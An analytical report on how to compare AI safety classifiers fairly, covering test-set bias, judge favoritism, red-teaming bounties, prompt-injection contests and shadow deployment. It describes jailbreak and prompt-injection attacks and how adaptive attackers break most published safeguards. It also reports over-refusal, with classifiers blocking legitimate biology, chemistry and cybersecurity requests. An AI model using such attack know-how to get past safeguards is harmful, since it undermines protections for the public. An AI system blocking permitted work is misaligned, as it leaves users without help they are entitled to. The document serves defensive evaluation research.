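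Eleven of the 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% on a sample of the removed items, far above chance, so Haiku's choices reflected a general pattern. Models that more often guessed the same as Haiku also lost more from the filtering. The correlation was 0.89, or 0.58 without one model that almost always chose the first option. A challenger that resembles the incumbent would therefore gain less from a test built on the incumbent's failures than a dissimilar one would. These results come from a test of guessing, so they support the mechanism but don't show how large the effect is for safeguards.

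Labeling errors worsen the distortion. Phang and colleagues found that filtering against stronger models selected questions on which human labelers disagreed more. Suppose an incumbent is right about 99% of 10,000 requests and the labels are right about 98%. The incumbent will disagree with the labels about 300 times, and in about 200 of those cases the label is wrong. A challenger can then outscore the incumbent by matching the wrong labels.

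Researchers can also build a test from questions that certain models already handled well, which favors those models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused. A model from one of those families might score well simply because its family's refusals were used to choose the questions. The researchers checked for this and attributed the five families' higher scores to the strength of the Claude and GPT models among them. That is plausible, but a favorable filter would also raise the average.

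A better test draws requests from one pool, runs both methods on all of them with equal effort, and keeps every request on which either method fails. In the earlier example, this gives 1,600 requests, and each method fails on 1,000 of them. Taking an equal number of failures from each method would hide the difference if one failed twice as often as the other.

Even the better test becomes biased when a third method arrives. If the newcomer also has 1,000 failures and shares 400 with each of the others, it will fail on at most 800 of the 1,600 requests in the pool, while the others each fail on 1,000. To correct this, the developer has to run the newcomer on the whole pool and add its other failures to the pool. The test's failure rates also don't measure how often the methods fail in ordinary use, and the disputed labels remain. A random sample of requests avoids the selection, but a developer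 would need about 10,000 harmful requests to see 100 failures from a method that fails 1% of the time.

### Attackers and users who have adapted

Attackers may have studied an incumbent for years before a challenger appears. Suppose the incumbent let through 2% of attacks in its first week and lets through 10% now. A challenger that lets through 4% in its first week looks better today, even though the incumbent did better at the same age. This bias toward the challenger should shrink as attackers learn about the challenger.

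But incumbents also improve over time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again, and it spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. After a year of such repairs, an incumbent may do very well against published attacks that its challenger has never been exposed to. A test made from old attacks can therefore favor the incumbent, while a test by attackers who know only the incumbent's remaining weaknesses favors the challenger.

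Some of the evidence on GPT-6 Astra reduces this problem. OpenAI reported results on 1,810 attacks from contests that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' defenses, ran in the first four months of 2026. The attacks hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. With 15 attempts per scenario, they succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released both models after April, so attackers probably hadn't practiced on either. The comparison is fairly even in that respect, but we can't tell from it how well Astra will hold up once attackers have studied it.

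OpenAI also tested Astra with attackers that adapt during a conversation, and kept these attackers out of Astra's training. Excluding them guards against a different bias, in which a challenger looks strong because its developer trained it on the test. But an attacker that adapts over one conversation still has far less experience than a community that has shared findings for a year.

Ordinary users adapt too, which biases the comparison in the incumbent's favor. People with harmless requests learn which wording triggers a refusal and avoid it. Suppose two methods would each refuse 50 of 1,000 harmless medical questions as people first phrase them. With experience, users reword 40 of those the incumbent refused, and it now accepts them. Its logged false refusal rate falls to 1%. If the rewording makes no difference to the challenger, it still refuses 5% of the same questions and looks five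 times as strict.

Rewording has the opposite effect for harmful requests. The log accumulates requests that users phrased to get past the incumbent, and a challenger that relies on different cues may catch many of them. The same month of traffic can therefore understate the challenger's advantage on false refusals and overstate its advantage on missed harm.

There seem to be few published measurements of how much users do this, but some product designs would encourage it. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards strict enough to block some legitimate work, and lets users easily retry a request on a less capable model. If security workers got used to starting with the weaker model, their requests would no longer appear in Sol's traffic, and Sol's false refusal rate would seem to fall even though the safeguard had not changed.

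OpenAI's method for forecasting a new model's behavior shows why replay doesn't solve this problem. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and labeled the answers automatically. It checked the method by having GPT-5.5 redo its own final answers. The simulated rates of rule-breaking typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2.

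That is encouraging, but the users in those conversations were writing to GPT-5.5, which had also written all the earlier answers. Putting GPT-5.5 back into its own conversations can't reveal errors that come from putting a different model there. OpenAI says its forecasts are imperfect because traffic changes over time, but that they still correlate highly with what happens after release.

To correct for attackers' experience with the incumbent, a developer can give the same people equal time to study both methods, then test the challenger again some months after launch. If the developer kept records of the incumbent's early months, it can also compare the two methods at the same length of time after launch, provided that attackers were about as skilled then as they are now.

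To control for users' experience with the deployed method, a comparison can recruit people who have used neither method, give them a goal and let them choose their own words. But newcomers differ from experienced users, and nobody can give a rival method a year of worldwide attention before releasing it.

### Borrowed policies, labels and judges

A safety classifier needs a policy defining what counts as harmful. *SafePyramid* (2026) notes that developers typically train classifiers on a fixed list of risks, and that safety tests tend to use fixed lists too. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), each version of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, was trained and tested on a single list, which had six categories of harm at first and 13 later.

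If the test uses the incumbent's policy to decide which answers are correct, a challenger loses points wherever its own policy differs. Suppose two classifiers each follow their own policy perfectly, and the policies disagree about 50 of 1,000 requests. Under the incumbent's policy, the incumbent scores 100% and the challenger 95%. Under the challenger's policy, the scores are reversed. Neither comparison measures how well the classifiers follow their own policies.

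Researchers have begun to test image classifiers under more than one policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* trains a classifier under one of five policies and tests it under others. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) includes cases in which the same image is acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another, so a classifier that has only memorized its original categories will get some of them wrong. A developer comparing two classifiers could score both under the incumbent's policy, the challenger's, and a third that neither was trained on.

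A shared test still leaves some differences uncorrected. *Poly-Guard* (2025) ran 19 classifiers from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others on one dataset. Many of the commercial classifiers return a verdict without a score, so researchers can't adjust them all to the same false refusal rate. Testing against a third policy also doesn't settle which policy is right. If the developer intends to keep the incumbent's policy, a challenger that can't follow it has a real disadvantage.

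The deployed method may also supply the labels used in the comparison. If its verdicts count as the truth, it scores 100% regardless of its mistakes, and a rival scores higher by copying those mistakes than by correcting them.

Human review removes only part of this bias. *PatchBench* (2026), a set of 400 harmful answers for testing repairs to models, began with 27,870 jailbreak prompts. The researchers kept only answers that WildGuard, a safety classifier, had flagged as unsafe, then ranked them and checked the top candidates by hand. Reviewers could remove WildGuard's false alarms but couldn't restore harmful answers it had missed. This matters less for testing repairs, but if someone used the same 400 answers to compare classifiers, WildGuard would have a perfect detection rate because it had already flagged them all. To avoid this, people also need to label a random sample of the answers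 that the incumbent did not flag.

Judges can also favor related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families in 9,312 trials. No model judged its own answers. A judge's support for a family is the share of comparisons it awards to that family, counting a tie as half.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in percentage points |
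|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The differences come from unrounded figures. Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and changed the judge, which removed the effect of answer quality, and found the same bias in Qwen's and Yi's judges. The more obvious calculation compares how much a judge supports its own family with how much it supports the others. It made Qwen's judge look strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi's slightly biased against its own family, because Qwen's answers were better and all the judges tended to prefer them.

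Familiarity may partly explain the family effect, since text from a judge's own family was easier for the judge to predict. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity caused the effect.

Other studies also found this bias but differ on which judges have it. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges scored their own families higher and that Llama and Mistral judges did not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that models based on Qwen tended to favor one another and that an older LLaVA model favored its successors. A developer therefore can't look up a standard correction for a model family and has to measure the bias of the judge it plans to use.

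If the incumbent relies on alignment training, a judge model from its family would favor it. The judge can instead favor the challenger if the challenger was trained on text generated by the judge's family. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each large model's answers. The three large models then judged the copies against one another.

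When GPT-4o and Gemini were the judges, each preferred the copy of a small model that had been trained on its own answers. The bias score was 23.6% for one small model and 27.9% for the other. A score of 23.6% could arise if each judge gave the copy trained on its answers about 62% of the wins and the other judge gave that copy about 38%. When GPT-4o was paired with Llama instead, the score was close to zero. The bias grew with the share of training data that came from the model related to the judge.

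These four studies measured preferences about answers in general, so the effect on judgments of harm could be smaller. Li and colleagues found the largest effect on subjective questions, which suggests that this bias has little effect on clear refusals but does affect borderline answers.

An unfamiliar style can also mislead a judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a harmless behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. A challenger that declines requests in an unusual way could lose points for the same reason.

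The simplest correction is to use several judges from families unrelated to either method and check whether the ranking changes with the judge. Li and colleagues point out that most developers don't disclose their training data, so it is hard to know which judges are unrelated. Changing the judge also can't expose a preference that all the judges share. A developer needs human labels to detect that, and those are imperfect too. Awuni and colleagues had people compare 400 pairs of answers, and the two labelers whose work they kept agreed on only 266.

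## Can rival classifiers be tested against the same attackers?

A developer can avoid many of the biases in old logs and test sets by paying people to attack both methods from scratch. Anthropic has done something close to this for four generations of its Constitutional Classifiers. But the attackers worked under different conditions each time, and they succeeded so rarely that even large differences in the results could be due to chance.

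### Four generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first published test covered only one system. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to look for a single technique to make a protected model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives. In a separate automated test of improved classifiers, the protected model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Both tests compared the protected model with a model that had no classifier, so the results don't help a developer choose between two classifiers.

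A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems. The first, the last-generation system, uses one classifier for requests and another for answers. Attackers had learned to exploit the fact that the second classifier reads answers without the requests, so the second system uses an exchange classifier, which reads both together. The third, a two-stage system, saves computing power by having a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the fourth, the production-grade system, the first stage is a detector that reads the main model's internal activity.

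For each system, Anthropic gave red-teamers eight questions about such weapons and asked for one technique that worked on all eight. Language models wrote a scoring rubric for each question from an unprotected model's answers, then graded the answers the red-teamers obtained. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five questions.

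| System | Protected model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production-grade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Cunningham and colleagues report vulnerabilities per thousand queries because some systems received far more red-teaming than others. The two-stage system and the exchange classifier have almost identical rates. Red-teamers found five vulnerabilities in the two-stage system and two in the exchange classifier, but the two-stage system faced two and a half times as many queries.

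The query totals are also a flawed measure of effort because they depend partly on the classifier being tested. Some people may have joined the program to use the models for other purposes, so Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A stricter classifier refuses more queries, which pushes more users over the 5% line and increases the total.

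Besides the classifier, Anthropic also changed the protected model, as the table shows. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because the 2025 study found that the classifier mostly determines how well the system resists attack. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice. It raised the top bounty to $35,000, from as little as $25,000 in earlier campaigns, and shifted the rewards toward attacks that worked on more questions. It stopped deducting queries from a credit allowance. The campaigns were separate, and the later systems use newer models, so the later attackers probably knew more techniques.

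These changes don't all favor the same system. Practice questions, larger rewards and accumulated experience should have helped the later attackers, which would make the newer systems better than their rates suggest. Free queries probably led people to send more of them with less thought, which would lower the rate per query even if the classifier were no better. We can't tell from the published figures which effect was larger. The first two systems were about equally strict, however, since Cunningham and colleagues set both to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations.

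### What 21 successful attacks can establish

Cunningham and colleagues compare the rates without a significance test, but their counts are enough for one. Assume that vulnerabilities are independent rare events and that only the classifier differed. Red-teamers found 14 vulnerabilities in the last-generation and production-grade systems combined. The production-grade system received 198,000 of the 893,000 queries, or 22.2%. If the two were equally strong, each vulnerability would have had a 22.2% chance of turning up there, and the chance of finding at most one there would be:

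0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

The new system would get a result at least this favorable about 15% of the time even if it were no better. The same calculation works for the other systems.

| System compared with the last generation | Vulnerabilities expected at the old rate | Found | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 4.2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage | 10.6 | 5 | 0.11 |
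| Production-grade | 3.7 | 1 | 0.15 |
| All three newer systems together | 18.6 | 8 | 0.04 |

None of the three newer systems is clearly better than the old one when compared with it individually. The evidence is strongest for the two-stage system, which has a higher rate than the production-grade system but was tested on almost three times as many queries. Together, the three provide moderate evidence that the newer designs are harder to break. The p-value for this combined comparison should be discounted somewhat, because the three were combined only after the results were known, and a two-sided test would roughly double it.

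The best estimate is that attackers find vulnerabilities in the new, production-grade classifier about 73% less often per query than in the old one. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from 0.006 to 1.8, so the new classifier could be more than a hundred times harder to break or somewhat easier. This uncertainty is not evidence that the two are equally good.

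Anthropic would need roughly 900,000 queries on each of these two systems to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, if the true rates are the ones observed. The production-grade campaign took an estimated 1,736 hours for its 198,000 queries, so 900,000 would take about 7,900 hours per system. Distinguishing the exchange classifier from the last generation would take more than two million queries on each, because the difference in rates is smaller.

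The independence assumption is also generous, because someone who finds one working technique can often turn it into several reports. If the 13 vulnerabilities came from a handful of ideas, they would provide less information than 13 unrelated ones. Allowing for this would probably raise all the p-values.

Cunningham and colleagues emphasize universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that get harmful answers to all eight questions. Red-teamers found four against the last-generation system and none against the production-grade one. But the older system received more queries, so even if the two were equally strong, there would be about a 37% chance that all four would be found against the older one.

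Test results also depend on who the attackers are. No participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. If those experts had attacked only one of the four systems, that system would have looked worse for reasons unrelated to its design.

### Why attackers have to adapt

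A developer can get much more data by replaying recorded attacks. Cunningham and colleagues ran several classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. Every classifier faced the same attacks, and nobody had to wait weeks for a rare successful attack. But the people who wrote those attacks weren't trying to beat the classifiers that Anthropic later tested on them.

Testing against a fixed set of attacks can make a weak safeguard look excellent. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published safeguards, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They used adaptive attackers, which study each safeguard and revise their approach based on how it responds. These succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One model, trained to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads, had let through 2% of a fixed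 set of attacks but let through 96% of the adaptive ones.

Old attacks can also favor whichever method their authors weren't trying to beat. Letting attackers adapt to both methods removes much of that bias.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures shouldn't be used to rank the 12 safeguards. They followed each safeguard's original test where they could and chose the attack most likely to work against it. That is a good way to find out whether a safeguard can be broken, but comparing safeguards also requires equally capable attackers with the same goals.

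*Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a study of how attackers' adaptation affects a safeguard that shows the model untrusted text as an image. The researchers tested attacks developed and used without the safeguard, the same attacks with the safeguard on, and attacks developed against the safeguard. A safeguard that does well only in the second test has mostly benefited from being unfamiliar. The researchers also paid seven experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of work and let them try their attacks with or without the safeguard. Of 2,894 attack strategies, 386 worked on at least one model.

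Automated attackers can help make adaptation equal because a developer can reset them before each test, whereas a person can't forget a week spent on one classifier before starting on the next. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine safeguard configurations against the same adaptive program, with more than 20,000 attacks in total. Every safeguard that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held, through 15,000 attacks, was a filter in ordinary software that checked answers for secrets before the user saw them. The number of attacks was far from equal, but this strengthens the result because the safeguard that survived faced the most. However, filtering out known secrets is easier than recognizing dangerous advice, which a classifier must do.

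Resetting the program doesn't make it equally good at attacking every safeguard. On a selection of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them. If two classifiers differ mainly in weaknesses that only people find, the program's attacks will succeed about equally often against both.

### Fixed budgets and fairness rules

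Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, wrote down explicit rules before comparing 15 safeguards against attacks chosen from a pool of 19. There are five:

- All attackers have the same capabilities. They can send a single message and see only the model's answer, because studies that assume different powers aren't comparable.
- Attacks of the same type get the same number of queries. Real attackers pay for queries and risk detection if they send too many suspicious ones.
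- Only the safeguards that best preserve the quality of ordinary answers go forward. Luo and Han use rankings within similar groups, because they found no good justification for a fixed cutoff.
- Each attack keeps the same query budget when it faces the safeguards, so that it stays as strong as it was when they selected it.
- The final choice takes security, answer quality and computing cost into account, since an improvement in one often worsens another.

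Luo and Han count a goal as achieved if any attempt within the query budget succeeds. An attack with many variants gets fewer repetitions of each within that budget. Raising the budget from five queries per goal to 80 increased the share of goals achieved by plain harmful requests from 58% to 98% against Vicuna, an older open model.

These rules make the attackers more equal, but they don't always settle which classifier is better. Among classifiers that screen requests, WildGuard cut attack success by an average of 80% and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 by 54%. But WildGuard also lowered a measure of answer quality by 9.6%, compared with 0.8% for Prompt Guard 2. A stricter setting might have brought Prompt Guard 2's protection closer to WildGuard's, with some loss of answer quality.

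The main weakness is that Luo and Han chose the attacks by how well they worked on unprotected models. They acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular safeguard. They argue that choosing attacks with the safeguards in mind would have looked like cherry-picking, and that testing every attack against every safeguard would have taken too many resources. A developer comparing only two classifiers has an easier problem. It can give the same adaptive attacker the same number of queries against each and let the attacker decide how to use them.

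### Contests with several safeguards

In a public contest, hundreds of people can attack several safeguards over the same weeks for the same prizes. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes one built around a simulated email assistant. Participants tried to write an email that would make the assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the model reads. The 839 participants faced five safeguard setups, one of which combined the other four. The organizers told participants how each safeguard worked, so they could adapt their attacks to each one. The organizers also set each classifier to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails.

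Abdelnabi and colleagues explain that the share of submissions that succeed is a flawed way to compare the safeguards, because it depends on how teams spend their time as well as on each safeguard's strength. A team may make hundreds of failed attempts on the first safeguard it tries, find something that works, and then beat the next one quickly.

In a contest run by Nasr and colleagues, participants attacked the same model with and without a safeguard, not knowing which version they faced. With a detector called PromptGuard in place, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. A plausible reason is that the contest rewarded the shortest successful attack, so people who had already won kept submitting shorter versions. The detector itself is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

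Abdelnabi and colleagues measured what share of the teams that tried to break a safeguard ever did. They also counted how many attempts successful teams made before their first success, and later replayed the attacks through each detector.

| Safeguard | Teams that broke it in one scenario | Average attempts before first success | Attacks flagged on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60% |
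| Detector reading the model's internal activity | 44% | 159 | 76% |
| Language model instructed to look for injections | 32% | 506 | 99% |

All three measures give the same order, which is reassuring because they have different flaws. Teams chose which challenges to attempt, so the first column may compare different teams. The second leaves out teams that gave up, which probably understates the strength of the best safeguard. The number of attempts also varied widely between teams, with a mean of 506 and a standard deviation of 948. The third uses a fixed set of attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that the order also changed little when they looked only at teams that had solved several challenges.

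The organizers then strengthened the safeguards and ran a second phase. Fewer attacks succeeded, but the organizers had changed the classifiers, the instructions and several other things at once, so they don't claim to know which change helped. The attacks also changed. The original text classifier flagged 60% of the attacks from the first phase but only 42.5% of those from the second, while one version of the internal detector flagged 76% and 90%. A developer's estimate of the gap between the two safeguards would therefore depend on which phase its test attacks came from.

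A more recent contest compared models instead of add-on safeguards. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers hid the models' names and made the default choice effectively random to stop participants from favoring well-known targets. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers. But participants could still switch models freely, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

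Dziemian and colleagues also took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. So a developer can't learn much about two strong safeguards from attacks developed against a weak one, because both would probably stop nearly all of them.

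Gray Swan, which organized the contest, held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Repeating the contest regularly lets a developer enter its incumbent and challenger in the same round, instead of comparing a new score with an old one. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week contest against complete agent products, which could test the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself.

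### Assigning attackers at random

Participants in most contests choose their targets, so the best attackers may concentrate on one safeguard. Randomly assigning attackers to safeguards prevents this. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) describe an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. The game randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks for the chatbot. Over five weeks in late 2024, 15,448 players sent about 280,000 prompts.

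It also randomized the order of three safeguards: a filter for certain words, a second model that checked the conversation, and a long set of instructions to the chatbot. Players learn as they go, so a fixed order would have tested the first safeguard on beginners and the others on people with practice. But players had to beat each level to reach the next, so those who reached the second safeguard had already beaten another one. The cleanest comparison therefore uses only the first of the three that each player met.

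Pfister and colleagues measure a safeguard by the share of attackers who never succeed. This gives a player who made 500 attempts the same weight as one who made two, and it makes the attacker the unit of analysis, which matches the randomization. However, a player who quits out of boredom before succeeding counts as a failed attacker, so a tedious safeguard can look strong.

Even with random assignment, Pfister and colleagues decline to conclude which type of safeguard is best. They put more work into the instructions than into the checking model, and they say it is hard to make different safeguards equally restrictive. Randomization balances the attackers, but it can't correct for a rival that its developers built carelessly or set too loosely.

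Anthropic could use the same design to compare two classifiers. It would put both on the same model, use the same questions and rewards, and randomly assign red-teamers to one or the other over the same weeks. But the test would need many red-teamers. If 10% of them could break the incumbent and 5% could break the challenger, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 435 people in each group. The total of about 870 is more than twice the number Anthropic invited to its 2025 test, and the groups would need to be even larger if successes were rarer.

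The test would need fewer people if each person attacked both classifiers in random order, because the two groups of attackers would no longer differ in skill. But people would reuse ideas from the first classifier on the second. If practice on the classifier already in use helps people attack the new one more than the reverse, randomizing the order won't fully remove the bias.

### What counts as equal effort

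Each of these designs needs a unit of effort, and the choice of unit can change which classifier looks better. An automated attacker can send thousands of queries in the time a person takes to write one good attack. Giving attackers equal hours is fairer to people who work slowly, but an expert can do more in an hour than a beginner, and participants usually report their own hours. Equal pay is closer to what a real attacker cares about, but the same amount buys more skill in some places than in others.

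Attackers with equal access to two classifiers can also get different amounts of information from them. A classifier that cuts off an answer partway may reveal more about what triggered it than one that blocks the request at the start. A developer could hide that feedback to make the test more even, but real attackers would still have it.

Nasr and colleagues avoid much of this problem by assuming that attackers have plenty of computing power. They test whether a safeguard can be broken at all, not how hard it is to break. This is a sensible standard for a claim that a safeguard is secure, but it is less useful for choosing between two imperfect classifiers, since both will eventually fail and the test won't distinguish them. For that choice, the difference between 89 attempts and 506 matters, at least against attackers who would give up or get banned in between.

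A developer can report how the share of attackers who succeed rises with effort, instead of reporting it at a single level of effort. One classifier might stop nearly all attackers for the first 100 queries and then fail quickly, while another lets some through early but holds up better against people who persist. The first would be better against casual misuse, and the second against a well-funded group.

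## What can live traffic show without leaving people unprotected?

Paid attackers can help a developer find out which classifier is harder to break, but not how often a classifier will refuse a nurse's question about an overdose, or what the nurse will do next. To learn that, the developer has to study the people who use the model. It can do this without switching off the current classifier, and the possible study designs differ mainly in how much they change what users receive.

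### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, a developer runs a new safeguard on real traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. The existing safeguard still determines what gets blocked, so users and outsiders have the same protection as before. The developer learns how often the new safeguard would intervene, how much computing power it needs, and where its decisions differ from those of the existing one.

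Cunningham and colleagues tested their production-grade classifier this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Its first stage, a detector that uses little compute, passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage that uses more. That share determines much of the running cost, and a developer can't learn it from a collection of attacks.

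The 0.05% includes every query the system would have blocked, rightly or wrongly. In a million queries, the system would flag 500. If 100 of those were real attempts to get help with weapons, the false refusal rate would be about 0.04%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but until people label the flagged queries, it is an upper limit on that rate.

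A low average refusal rate can also hide frequent refusals for a few people. If one query in a thousand came from a chemist and all the refusals fell on chemists, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing half their queries. Real refusals are surely less concentrated than that, but they are still uneven. Sharma and colleagues found that their 2025 classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their internal detector flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of a later model, Claude Fable 5. One tester found that it passed about 8% of a general set of tasks to a weaker model, while another reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

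Shadow deployment tests a classifier's decisions but not the software that acts on them. During Anthropic's 2025 red-teaming, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. A shadow test doesn't cut off answers, so it would have missed this error.

Like an unprotected copy, a shadow test can't show how people respond to being blocked, because anyone whose message the challenger flags still gets an answer. After launch, some would retry and others would give up, so there could be more or fewer refusals than there were flags in the test.

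### A 7.6-fold improvement, or 1.5-fold

Anthropic announced the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% published for the original Constitutional Classifiers. But the two papers contain several other figures that could serve as the baseline.

| Baseline | Refusal rate | Change with the new system's 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% | 880-fold reduction |
| Improved 2025 classifiers, rules on four types of weapon | About 1.74% | 35-fold reduction |
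| Improved 2025 classifiers, rules on chemical weapons only | 0.38% | 7.6-fold reduction |
| Last-generation system, as rebuilt for the newer study | 0.073% | 1.5-fold reduction |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 32% increase |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 39% increase |

Anthropic could have chosen a higher baseline than 0.38%, which would have made the improvement look even larger. The new system's rules cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the 2025 figure with the most similar rules is 1.74%. But the 2025 figures are poor baselines for other reasons. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals when Sharma and colleagues added classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, and Anthropic said at the time that the increase wasn't statistically significant.

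The units also differ, because the 0.38% is a share of conversations and the 0.05% is a share of queries. If a typical conversation had eight queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 0.4% of conversations would include a refusal. The change of unit could then explain the whole 7.6-fold improvement. But refusals probably cluster in the same conversations, so the change of unit likely explains only part of the improvement.

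The 0.073% is a much better baseline because Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design themselves and measured its refusals as a share of live queries. The comparison is still imperfect because the systems guarded different Claude models, whose users may ask different things. They also say in an appendix that the live refusal rates come from the first week after each system's deployment, but in the main text they attribute the 0.05% to the month-long shadow test.

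The live rates also show why a developer shouldn't rely on a public collection of conversations to make two classifiers equally strict. The last-generation system and the exchange classifier each refused 0.1% of one such collection, but on live traffic the last-generation system refused almost twice as often as the exchange classifier. Either the collection was a poor substitute for real traffic, or traffic to the two models differed.

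The final system refused more than both the exchange classifier and the two-stage system, but it used much less computing power. It needed 3.5% as much as the last-generation system, compared with 27.8% for the two-stage system and 150% for the exchange classifier. Red-teamers also found fewer vulnerabilities per query in the final system, though the difference could be due to chance.

An old published figure depends on the rules, threshold, traffic and unit of measurement used at the time, as well as on the quality of the method. Developers can correct for this by running the incumbent again alongside the challenger. A shadow deployment makes this easy, because a developer can send the same exchanges to both classifiers in the same month.

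Later announcements have the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an updated classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. But Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which left a lot of room to improve. The company says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful content, but it doesn't give a rate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities.

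Anthropic also says that, as a precaution, it blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and that it can widen or narrow this "safety margin". Fewer refusals can therefore come from a better classifier, a narrower margin or more permissive rules. To measure how much the classifier itself improved, a developer has to hold the margin and the rules fixed.

### Giving the challenger some control

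To see how people respond to the challenger's refusals, a developer has to act on at least some of its decisions. The most cautious way is to run both classifiers and block an exchange if either flags it. Any exchange the incumbent would have blocked still gets blocked, but more harmless requests can be blocked too. If the incumbent blocks 730 of a million queries and the challenger blocks 500, together they block between 730 and 1,230, depending on how much they overlap.

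A developer can run an experiment by giving a random half of users both the incumbent classifier and the new one, and the other half only the incumbent. The difference between the groups shows how people react to the additional refusals. It doesn't show what would happen if the developer retired the incumbent, because everyone in the study still has it.

To estimate directly how switching affects refusals, complaints, repeated attempts and users who leave, the developer has to assign users at random to the incumbent or the challenger. Clinical equipoise can justify this if experts consider both methods adequate. If the challenger is worse, the extra risk falls on the users assigned to it and on anyone they might harm.

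Large developers have more than enough traffic to measure refusals this way. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between refusal rates of 0.073% and 0.050%, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, requires about 180,000 queries in each group if queries are independent. In practice it requires more, because one person sends many queries and these are not independent. A sample of 5,000 queries would contain only two or three refusals at the lower rate.

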